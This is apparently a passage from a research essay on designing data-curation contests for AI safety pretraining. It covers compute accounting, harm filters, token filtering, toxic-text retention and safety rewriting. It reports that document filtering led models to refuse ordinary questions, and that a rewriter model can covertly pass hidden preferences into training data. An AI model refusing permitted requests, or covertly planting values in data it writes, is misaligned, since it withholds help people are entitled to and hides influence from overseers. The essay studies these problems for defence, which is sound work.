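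The organisers of a small contest can influence which entry wins through pool size alone. DataComp-LM's second scale trains a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens, and a pool of 1.64 trillion tokens favours strict filters. If the pool held only 2 billion tokens, an unfiltered entry would make 14 passes, well beyond the crossing point of three passes, and would probably beat RefinedWeb. Training takes the same compute in both cases. A safety contest could therefore include one division with a deliberately small pool, to test whether an intervention that wins when text is plentiful still wins when it's scarce.

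The result concerns quality filters and is not an argument against harm filters. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model copes with junk by handling it separately from good text. This doesn't help someone who wants a model not to know how to steal a car, because a larger model will probably learn the instructions in a forum post better than a smaller one would.

Their appendix has a simple model that shows the difference. When a large, well-trained model answers a question, it is assumed to take a vote among similar training examples. Let p be the share of those votes for the right answer before filtering. Let r be the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right examples that it keeps. Filtering then improves the loss on that question by

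−log( p + (1 − p) · r ).

If nearly every document gives the right answer, p is close to 1 and a filter can add very little. Mohri and colleagues found that, among web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, those supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. In safety, good responses may not be the majority. Suppose that when someone asks on a web page how to break into a car, the reply is a warning 20% of the time and instructions 80% of the time. A filter that keeps half of the warnings and a tenth of the instructions raises the share of warnings to 56%, while a cruder filter that removes nine-tenths of both leaves it at 20%. More compute does not remove the better filter's advantage, because the formula already describes a model with enough capacity and training.

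### The accounts of one safety study

*Alignment Pretraining* was not a competition entry, but its runs are a useful example of how to count tokens. The unfiltered model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion in midtraining. For the filtered model, removing documents about AI left 453.5 billion unique tokens for pretraining, and randomly drawn repeats brought the total back to 500 billion. The filtered run therefore stayed within the budget, with an average of 1.1 passes over the kept text. If the draws were independent, about 90% of that text appeared once, 9% twice and the rest more often.

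Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that this repetition raises loss by about 0.00002 bits per byte, a hundredth of the smallest difference they could reliably detect. The formula comes from much smaller models and from repeating a whole dataset, but the increase would be negligible even if the estimate were far off. The team could also have refilled with fresh web text, since the source dataset holds trillions of tokens. This would have avoided the repeats but introduced documents that the unfiltered model had never trained on.

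For the synthetic-data runs, the study's overview of its models lists 5 billion tokens of invented documents about AI on top of the 500 billion in pretraining, and another 500 million on top of the 50 billion in midtraining. The study's list of training settings, however, gives 500 billion for pretraining, without the extra tokens. If the overview is right, the synthetic-data models trained on 555.5 billion tokens and the others on 550 billion. The additional pretraining alone would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, ten times as much as a whole run at DataComp-LM's smallest scale.

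Under a strict budget, the team would have had to remove 5.5 billion tokens of ordinary text to make room, most simply by dropping them at random. With the filtered corpus, they wouldn't have had to drop anything, because the filter left a gap of 46.5 billion tokens in pretraining. The 5 billion synthetic tokens could have filled part of that gap, and repeated web text could have filled the other 41.5 billion. The alternative to a strict budget is to keep the larger total and give the unfiltered model 5.5 billion more tokens of web text as a control.

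An extra 1% of training is unlikely to explain the study's large drop in misaligned answers. But competition entrants may be only half a point apart, and letting them add tokens "on top" would reward whoever added the most. A later stage can also matter more than its token count suggests. After midtraining, some of the study's models trained on another billion tokens, half synthetic and half replayed. That is only 0.2% more text, but in a competition it would change the training recipe as well as the budget, because the team also raised the learning rate again after it had fallen to zero.

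### The cost of rewriting everything

Neither DataComp nor DataComp-LM limits the compute used to prepare data. This hardly matters for a word-counting filter, but rewriting the text can take more compute than the training run.

To process one token, a language model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a generator with G parameters needs about 2G operations per token it writes. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations again. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 6N operations per training token. For a training set of D tokens, written once and used once,

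rewriting / training = 2GD / 6ND = G / (3N).

D cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the sizes of the two models. The table gives the ratio for an 8-billion-parameter generator at three of DataComp-LM's scales. All compute figures are multiples of the training compute.

| Trained model | Writing D new tokens | Reading D and writing D | Scoring the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 6.5 | 13 | 370 |
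| 1.4 billion | 1.9 | 3.8 | 108 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.39 | 0.77 | 22 |

The basic estimate leaves out the prompt. A generator has to process the original document before it can rewrite it, which takes another 2G operations per token and doubles the total if the two versions are equally long. Instructions, rejected drafts and any reasoning before the answer add more. The estimate also assumes that an operation takes as long in generation as in training, but a generator that writes one token at a time often uses its hardware less efficiently than a training run. An entrant may, however, rewrite only the documents that need it. If these make up 2% of the training set, the compute for rewriting at the smallest scale falls from 13 times the training compute to about a quarter of it. If the model trains on the rewritten text for several passes, the entrant still has to rewrite it only once.

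Filtering can take even more compute, as the last column shows. An entrant who asks the same 8-billion-parameter model to judge every document in the pool must process 57 tokens for each token in the training set. This is a good reason to start with a classifier that needs little compute and reserve the large model for doubtful cases. A filter that uses more compute isn't necessarily better. When Li and colleagues compared quality filters, a simple word-based classifier led to a score of 30.2 on their core tests, versus 28.6 for prompting a language model to assess each document.

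### Cap it, report it or ignore it

There is a reasonable case for ignoring preparation compute, because a developer can prepare a dataset once and train many models on it, and because the ratio G/(3N) shrinks as the trained model grows. For a dense 1-trillion-parameter model, writing the whole training set with an 8-billion-parameter generator would add less than 0.3% to the training compute. If the contest is meant to find methods for models of that size, it makes little sense to penalise an entrant for the high ratio at 412 million parameters.

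Fairness is a reason to count the compute used to rewrite data. DataComp-LM has a small scale so that groups with little money can take part. Rewriting its training set at that scale with an 8-billion-parameter model would add about 170 hours to the 26-hour training run at the same efficiency, or twice that if processing the prompt is included. If this compute were not counted, a group that can afford only the training would compete against groups that spend many times as much on data, and the leaderboard would not show the difference.

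A cap on preparation compute is difficult to set. Suppose entrants may use as much compute for preparation as for training. At 6.9 billion parameters they could rewrite the whole training set, but at 412 million they could rewrite only about 8% of it, counting the prompt. The rule would allow an intervention at one scale and mostly forbid it at another, so entrants couldn't test it on small models before scaling it up. Organisers also couldn't enforce the cap reliably, because companies that sell access to their models often don't disclose parameter counts, and an entrant could leave failed attempts out of its report.

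The best default seems to be for entrants to report which models they used, how many tokens those models processed and wrote, and what this cost, including discarded drafts. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute, but they are easy to document. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a cost of about $500 per billion synthetic tokens for part of its corpus. At that rate, the 5.5 billion tokens for one model would cost about $2,750, compared with about $35,000 to train the model. Publishing these figures next to the safety scores could show readers whether an entry won because of a better idea or higher spending. Organisers could also rank entries below a modest spending limit separately.

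## Filtering: keeping, dropping and repeating documents

Every competition compared above allows filtering, which suits the common safety research aim of building a model that never learns certain dangerous facts. Several groups have pursued this aim by training similar models with and without text on one subject, much as in a contest.

### Score, threshold, drop, refill

An entrant who builds a safety filter scores every document for how harmful it seems, picks a threshold, drops the documents above it, and refills the token budget with other text. Suppose a scorer gives the honeybee entry in the invented pool 0.01, the story about the lying ship's computer 0.30, and the forum post on car theft 0.90. A threshold of 0.5 drops only the forum post. A threshold of 0.2 also drops the story, so the entrant has to use the honeybee entry three times to fill the budget.

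Chen and colleagues compared several scorers for finding and removing text about weapons of mass destruction. The one that needs the least compute measures how densely names from a list occur in a document. They also fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples, and prompted a much larger model with a written description of harmful content, but running the larger model on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. Another scorer compares two models, one of which specialises in harmful text. If the specialised model predicts a document much better than the ordinary one does, the document probably resembles the harmful text.

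A scorer also needs a definition of harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sorts harmful web pages into "topical" and "toxic" according to their intent, and offers a filtering model called HarmFormer. Intent matters because a court report on a car theft and a guide to stealing cars share much of their vocabulary, so a filter that only matches keywords would drop both.

### False positives when harmful text is rare

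Most web text is harmless, so even an accurate filter can drop many more good documents than bad ones. Let π be the share of harmful documents in the pool. Let r be the share of harmful documents that the filter catches, called its recall, and f the share of harmless documents that it flags by mistake. The filter's precision, meaning the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, is

precision = r · π / (r · π + f · (1 − π)).

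If a pool of one million documents contains 1,000 harmful ones, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate drops 950 of them and misses 50. It also drops 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless documents, so only 8.7% of the 10,940 documents it drops are harmful.

On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless documents, the same filter would flag 950 harmful documents and 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. This filter has an F1 of 0.97 on the balanced test set and 0.16 on the pool. For even 50% precision on the pool, the entrant would need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

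Losing 1% of a large pool does little damage if the losses are spread evenly across subjects, but false positives tend to fall on subjects close to the one being filtered out. If all 9,990 false positives came from a subject with 20,000 documents, such as microbiology, the filter would remove about half of it. Researchers therefore test models trained on filtered text for knowledge of related harmless subjects as well as general knowledge.

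*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2026) removed text related to biological threats, and its figures show how far a filter's precision can fall outside a test set. The filter's first stage is a blocklist that flags any document with at least two of 6,178 technical terms. On a test set where 36% of the documents were relevant, the blocklist caught 98% of them with 44% precision. On the pretraining text, it flagged 8.42% of all documents. The team also ran a trained classifier on the flagged documents, and those that scored above 0.5 made up only 0.94% of all documents. If that classifier is roughly right, the blocklist's precision on the pretraining text was about 11%.

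Chen and colleagues' prompted model had the best F1 on test documents, 0.96 against 0.94 for their small fine-tuned model. But when they added it to the fine-tuned model as a second step, the combined filter slightly increased harmful knowledge. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web pages. A contest avoids this problem by scoring the trained model instead of the classifier.

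Entrants can estimate precision in advance only if they know roughly how common harmful text is. Maini and colleagues propose a safety report card for datasets, which shows the distribution of safety scores in a sample and the frequency of several kinds of harmful content per million tokens. Contest organisers could publish one for the pool.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in midtraining. Their strong filter dropped every document the blocklist flagged. Their weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it passed flagged documents to the classifier, which cleared about half of them. The training data for the filtered models included a little repeated text to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens.

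The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for more dangerous ones. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also used a completion test, in which they showed the model the four options separately and compared the probability it gave to each.

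| Filter | Dropped in pretraining | Dropped in midtraining | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters brought the completion score down to about chance. On multiple choice, the weak filter halved the model's margin above chance. The results don't show which filter is better, because the gap between their multiple-choice scores is smaller than the standard error of each score, which is about 1.6 points with 868 questions. A leaderboard based on this test alone would often rank similar filters by luck.

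The two entries are even harder to compare because they differ in what they added as well as in what they removed. In midtraining, the weak filter's refill consisted of documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the amount of science stayed about the same. The strong filter couldn't use these documents because it drops everything the blocklist flags. The weak filter's lead over the unfiltered model in general knowledge comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, so the extra science probably didn't cause it.

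Filtering had its clearest advantage when the team tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times more than the existing post-training defences could withstand. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal activations when the unwanted subject comes up. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking had done better than filtering on the multiple-choice test, so organisers who score only the freshly trained model would miss much of what a filter achieves.

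The filter did not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Adding invented documents with false biology to the midtraining text gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

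Chen and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 33.7% to 30.8% on a similar multiple-choice test, with no significant loss on harmless tests. They refilled from a larger initial pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. Since guessing gives 25%, they report the change as

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

On the same scale, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 50%. These results don't show which filter is better, because the models and questions were different. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model also scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so there was less knowledge to remove. A contest with a shared pool could settle which filter works better, provided the unfiltered model is good enough at the hazardous subject for a filter to make a visible difference.

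*Deep Ignorance* also helps to assess the worry that a public list of kept documents reveals the dropped ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not release their filtered dataset, but they fine-tuned a filtered model on 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had scored highest for hazardous content. The model learned noticeably less from these than from the same number of tokens of specialist papers, which are already public. The team acknowledges that an attacker with all the removed text might do better. For this subject, at least, a list that reveals the dropped documents seems less useful to an attacker than the specialist papers.

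### Harmful passages inside harmless documents

An entrant can't use a list of document identifiers to remove individual sentences. If a long history of medicine contains one hazardous paragraph, the entrant has to keep or drop the whole text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, worked with single tokens. As a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject they chose medicine, and they tried to remove it while preserving biology. Their classifier considers the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. They then treated the medical tokens in one of two ways:

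- **Loss masking** gives each medical token a training weight of 0, so the model uses it only as context.
- **Removal** also sets the weight to 0, but replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

One study trained models of 521 million parameters on text after filtering between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

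Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford measure this as a compute slowdown, which is the compute spent on the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. Each classifier in these runs used the threshold that maximised its F1, so the two filters may have removed different amounts of useful text. The experiment with many thresholds is therefore stronger evidence for filtering tokens rather than documents. Both kinds of filter brought scores on two medical exams down to around chance.

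Token filters still depend on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate by catching almost all the medical text, but it also catches a lot of harmless text. The model then loses some general ability, though larger models can learn more from what remains.

Neither form of token filtering fits the existing rules. A DataComp-style list cannot specify either one. In DataComp-LM's filtering track, entrants may cut words out of a document, but they can't add a placeholder to the organisers' vocabulary or set a token's weight to 0. They could delete the medical tokens, but the model would then train on sentences with missing words, which Rathi and Radford did not test. Organisers who want finer filtering without letting entrants edit the text could give each paragraph of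 the pool its own identifier, and keep a document's remaining paragraphs together and in order.

### Labels that the training program has to act on

Some methods use document labels but don't remove anything before training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, a form of knowledge localization. They reserved a small part of the network for learning an unwanted subject, then deleted that part after training.

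Their main experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. The unwanted subject was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, the team reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Articles labelled as biology updated only this reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, the training program switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles had no label and updated the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

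The method's main attraction is that it tolerates missed labels. Once the reserved part begins to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject mostly updates that part too. In one run on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

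On Wikipedia, the team compared localization with a filter that dropped biology and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of general ability, localization left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. Localization needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. It withstood fine-tuning attacks only about as well as the filters did. The model relearned biology in 350 steps, the same as with the strict filter and slightly more than the 325 steps with the weaker one. The models were small, and the researchers measured knowledge of biology only by how well the model predicts text. It is still unknown how the method performs on a large model with a rare, dangerous subject.

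A fixed recipe rules out this method even if the entry format has a column for labels, because the training program has to block some updates, switch off part of the network for some documents, and edit the finished model. Organisers could build these steps into the recipe and let entrants compete on the labels. The contest would then show who labels best for this method, but entrants could not replace the method with a better one.

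### The case for keeping some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that developers should not assume that removing bad text improves a model. They suggest that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly internally, which makes it easier to suppress later. If the model sees too little toxic text, its representation of toxicity may overlap with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it would damage those too.

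To test this, they trained models of about one billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from the forum 4chan. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25%, with two training runs for each mixture. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which means finding the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activations the other way as the model writes. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output on Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

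| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment, though only slightly after instruction tuning. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the toxic-trained one. In what may be the fairest comparison, the toxic-trained model with weak steering was less toxic and better at predicting text than the clean model with strong steering. Steered models were least toxic when about 10% of the training text was toxic, and their toxicity rose again with larger shares.

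The evidence is weaker for resistance to attack. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of harmful requests against the toxic-trained model and 46% against the clean one. The difference is 15 requests out of 200, which could be due to chance.

The researchers also added the toxic text to a constant amount of clean text, so the total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. If the total were fixed, toxic posts would have to replace clean text, and the best share of toxic posts might be smaller.

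The most awkward finding for a contest is that the ranking of entries depends on when the organisers score them. The clean dataset wins by eight points if they test the base models, but the dataset with toxic text wins by eleven if they apply preference optimization first. A filtering track can accommodate both approaches, because entrants may keep as much toxic text as they like. However, the pool must contain some to begin with, and DataComp's organisers had removed most of it in advance.

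### Knowledge and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that *Deep Ignorance* and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* can both be right, despite their seemingly opposite advice, because they concern different things. Hazardous scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that has never trained on them lacks the facts. Toxicity is a tendency to respond in a certain way and requires no rare facts. The same is true of a willingness to help with harmful requests, which may be why Maini and colleagues found that filtering harmful text could leave a model more vulnerable to some attacks.

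O'Brien and colleagues are speculating here, and no one has yet tested the idea by applying both kinds of filter to one pool. Rathi and Radford's experiments give it some support. They taught their filtered models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford think this is easy for the model because it only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. To recognise toxicity, by contrast, a model must notice when familiar words are used harmfully.

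However, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. A list of identifiers permits only document filtering, so organisers should check for unnecessary refusals after post-training. The filtered models were also worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, which would be a problem for a developer who wants to allow some topics within a removed subject and refuse others.

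The division between knowledge and behaviour doesn't settle every case either. A model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in an artificial medical world even after they had removed every explicitly unsafe example.

### What a filter-only track can compare

A filter-only track suits questions about which pool documents a model should learn from, and how often. Entrants could compare scorers, thresholds and shares of toxic text without disputes over smuggled content. Organisers could also separate the effect of removing documents from the effect of the refill. If two entries differ in both filter and refill, organisers could make two more lists by swapping the refills, as long as neither refill contains documents that the other filter drops. Training on all four lists would show how much of the difference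 between the entries comes from each part. This swap would not work for the two filters in *Deep Ignorance*, because the strong filter drops the documents that made up the weak filter's refill. In such a case, organisers could refill both lists from documents that neither filter drops, so that the choice of refill no longer favours one list.

Such a track would need a pool with enough hazardous or toxic text for its removal to matter, and separate tests of knowledge and behaviour. Organisers should run these tests before and after a fixed round of post-training, and again after further fine-tuning. With a single combined safety score, a filter could score well for removing dangerous facts even if the model had become harder to train to refuse harmful requests.

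The track could not admit loss masking or knowledge localization, because both change how the model learns from a document that stays in the dataset. It would also exclude any method that needs text the pool lacks. An entrant could drop stories in which AI systems deceive people, as Tice and colleagues did when they removed documents about AI, but could show the model a better example only if the pool already contained one. Similarly, an entrant could decide whether the model trains on the forum post about car theft, but could not add the reason a decent person would refuse to help.

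## Rewriting pool documents

An entrant could have a language model rewrite the forum post on car theft as a warning, a lesson or a refusal instead of dropping it. Maini and colleagues did this with a large collection of harmful web pages, and the resulting model complied with about half as many harmful requests as one trained on the original text. But much of the new text came from the rewriting model, and a filtering track is supposed to exclude outside data.

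### From a harmful page to a lesson

The team started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and gave each page a safety score from 0 to 5. A page suitable for every reader gets a 0, mild swearing a 1, stereotypes or moderate violence a 3, detailed references to illegal activities a 4, and hate speech or instructions for illegal acts a 5. Two scorers rated each page, and the team kept the higher score, which catches more harmful pages but also marks more harmless ones as unsafe.

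Pages with a score of 0 stayed as they were. Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 for middle-school students. Twelve prompts specified different formats, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast, or a conversation between a parent and a child. They required the model to keep the main ideas, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even when quoted alone. Earlier, simpler prompts had produced sanitised summaries that left out important details.

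Pages with a score of 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues, in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains why, and suggests an alternative where there is one. Llama then turned the dialogues into articles about the ethical principle involved. The prompt for this step contained only the dialogue, so the original page could influence the article only through the dialogue.

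The forum post would probably score 5. It would first become a conversation in which someone asks how to steal a car and gets a refusal, and then an article on respecting other people's property.

### What each step achieved

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the text, then gave them all the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. After this tuning, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The models differed only after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the attack success rate after the GSM8K fine-tuning.

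| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 38.8% | |
| Pages with a score of 0 only | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| The same, plus rephrased pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| The same, plus moral-education articles | 20.0% | −5.1 |

Training only on the safest pages made the model more vulnerable than training on everything. A follow-up by much of the same team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), also found that a base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary text generation. Adding a harmfulness tag to the full method lowered the rate to 8.4%, but tagging is a different operation from rewriting.

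The additions are cumulative, so the table doesn't give the effect of each one alone. Three additions to the safest pages allow eight combinations, and the study reports four of them. These results don't show how well refusal dialogues would work without the rephrased pages. The effect of the moral articles is especially hard to judge, because Llama wrote them from the dialogues and they may teach much the same thing. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures it brought the smallest of the three, whether measured in points or as a share of the remaining attacks. It was also a large addition, since the group's Hugging Face page, locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, lists 2.81 million moral articles and 1.65 million refusal dialogues.

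Each model probably trained on the same total number of tokens, though the paper doesn't give the total for every row. The published settings for the finished model, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, specify 600 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues used the same total for both safe text alone and the full set of interventions.

Even with equal totals, some of the improvement might come from more varied text, because each addition either displaced some web text or reduced the number of times the model repeated it. This is less likely to be the main explanation because general ability hardly changed. The average over nine standard tests was 42.7% for the safest pages and 42.9% for the full mixture. A stronger test would add the same number of tokens of rewritten harmless pages.

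### What the rewriter adds

In one example from Safety Pretraining, Llama rewrote a short web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, as a conversation between a parent and a child. The paper prints only the opening of the conversation, which omits the city and the year. The opening sensibly adds that lynchings were often connected to racism and that everyone deserves kindness. It also adds a false detail, because the child describes people hanging from trees and the mob in Duluth used a lamp post.

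It is hard to measure how much knowledge enters this way. In the follow-up study, a model trained with the interventions from the start answered 12.7% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 6.0% for one trained only on safe text. The rewritten pages may have preserved facts that the filter would have removed, or Llama may have added facts that weren't in the original pages. But in the original study, adding rephrased pages lowered the TriviaQA score from 34.6% to 33.0%, so the effect isn't reliable.

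The model that rewrites the documents can also introduce values into the text. The moral articles in Safety Pretraining come from the chat version of Llama, which Meta had already trained to decline harmful requests, so some of the effects of Meta's post-training carry over into another model's pretraining text. If two entrants used the same pages and prompts, the one with the better-behaved rewriter might win.

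A paraphrase can even pass on preferences that no reader would notice in the text. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved dolphins, and then had it paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model rated as highly faithful and that contained no telltale words, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. It named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. When the sentences were insults about dolphins, the effect was 18 points. It was 11 points for eagles, under 3 for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

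This may matter little for a model trained from scratch. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that such hidden transfer is most consistent when both models derive from the same base model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in open models trained on number sequences. They found it only with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, and not when they trained all the parameters. It also usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA also explains the dolphin result.

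The risk is greater in a midtraining contest that starts from an existing model, since an entrant might choose the chat version of that model as the rewriter. Organisers could require entrants to use a rewriter from another model family.

### From paraphrase to refusal

The forum post can be rewritten in several ways, each with less of the original in it than the last.

| New version of the forum post | What comes from the post | What the rewriter supplies |
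|---|---|---|
| Light paraphrase | Every claim, including the theft method | New wording |
| Article on how thieves defeat the lock | The make of car and the weak lock | A new point of view |
| The same article with advice for owners | The make of car and the weak lock | The advice |
| Refusal dialogue | The topic of car theft | The request, the refusal and the reasons |
| Article on respecting property | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

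The light paraphrase is the only version that any rule on rewriting would clearly allow, but it is useless for safety because it still explains how to steal the car. The later versions are safer largely because the rewriter removes or adds content.

DataComp-LM's rules don't define a boundary between rewriting and insertion. If organisers need a single one, it seems reasonable to allow changes up to the third version, because a reader could still identify the post from the article, whereas the refusal dialogue would suit thousands of other posts about car theft equally well.

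Organisers could also avoid a single boundary and count the added text. Let nᵢ be the number of tokens in new document i, and uᵢ the share of them in sentences that the source doesn't support. The amount of inserted text is then

I = Σᵢ uᵢ · nᵢ.

Suppose the article with advice uses 50 of its 120 tokens to describe the lock and 70 to advise the owner. It would add 70 tokens to the count, while a refusal dialogue of the same length might add 110. Organisers could limit I or publish it next to the score.

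On this measure, *Safety Pretraining* could be one of the larger insertion experiments. Its rephrased pages alone come to about 100 billion tokens. If a third of that text were added explanation and the model trained on all of it once, I would be about 33 billion tokens, or 5.6% of the 600 billion training tokens. The synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining* came to 5.5 billion tokens.

### Evidence from capability research

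Developers also rephrase ordinary web pages to make models more capable, and several groups have varied the rewriter and the source separately. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, usually half original and half rewritten. In *BeyondWeb*, from the data company DatologyAI, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) used a similar mixture for models of about one billion parameters. The table shows how much the average test score changed when each group varied one factor. The two columns use different tests, so results can be compared only within a column.

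| Factor | Niklaus and colleagues | *BeyondWeb* |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompt | 3.5 points | Not tested separately |
| Model family of the rewriter | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Size of the rewriter, from 1 billion parameters up | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Quality of the source pages | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |

Where prompts were tested, the choice of prompt mattered most. With the same pages and the same rewriter, asking for a mathematical word problem led to a score of 15.3, and asking to extract the knowledge in textbook style led to 11.8. Unmodified pages from DataComp-LM's baseline dataset scored 13.8.

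Large rewriters had little advantage. In the study by Niklaus and colleagues, a rewriter with 1 billion parameters led to a slightly better score than one with 27 billion. In *BeyondWeb*, the gain from using a larger rewriter levelled off after 3 billion parameters, and the rewriter that itself scored lowest on tests produced the best training data. This suggests that rewriting does not work mainly by importing facts, because rewriters that store more facts should then have done better.

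Differences between model families seem to come from how they write. SmolLM2, the best rewriter in the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, had been trained on rewriting tasks during post-training. It often left the requested mathematical solutions unfinished, but its texts were varied. Qwen 3 followed the instructions more closely, but 7,619 of its 10,000 texts opened with "Problem:", and models learned less from them.

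The evidence is mixed on whether better source documents produce better rewrites. *Recycling the Web* (2025) found almost no consistent relationship between the quality of a page and the quality of its rewritten version. In its best mixtures, 81.7% of the added rewritten documents came from pages that a quality filter would normally discard. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) found that rewriting Portuguese text helped most when the source was already good. This effect was clear for the larger of its two models but weak for the one with 1.1 billion parameters.

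One experiment in *BeyondWeb* comes close to the abuse that DataComp-LM forbids. The team split each paragraph of a web corpus in two, kept only the second halves, and had Llama continue them. A model trained on the half-paragraphs and their continuations scored 46.2%, the same as one trained on the complete paragraphs. A model trained on repeated half-paragraphs scored 45.5%. The team warns that Llama was trained on far more than this corpus and may have added new knowledge. This is more likely with a continuation than with a paraphrase, because a continuation has to add content that isn't in the source.

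These studies suggest that facts added by the rewriter are a minor problem when the prompt asks only for a new format. The evidence is less reassuring for safety rewrites, where the prompt asks for reasons and judgements. The format can also inflate a score. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of their gains may come from texts that resemble the test questions, and refusal dialogues closely resemble a test in which a user makes a harmful request.

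### Tests that organisers could apply

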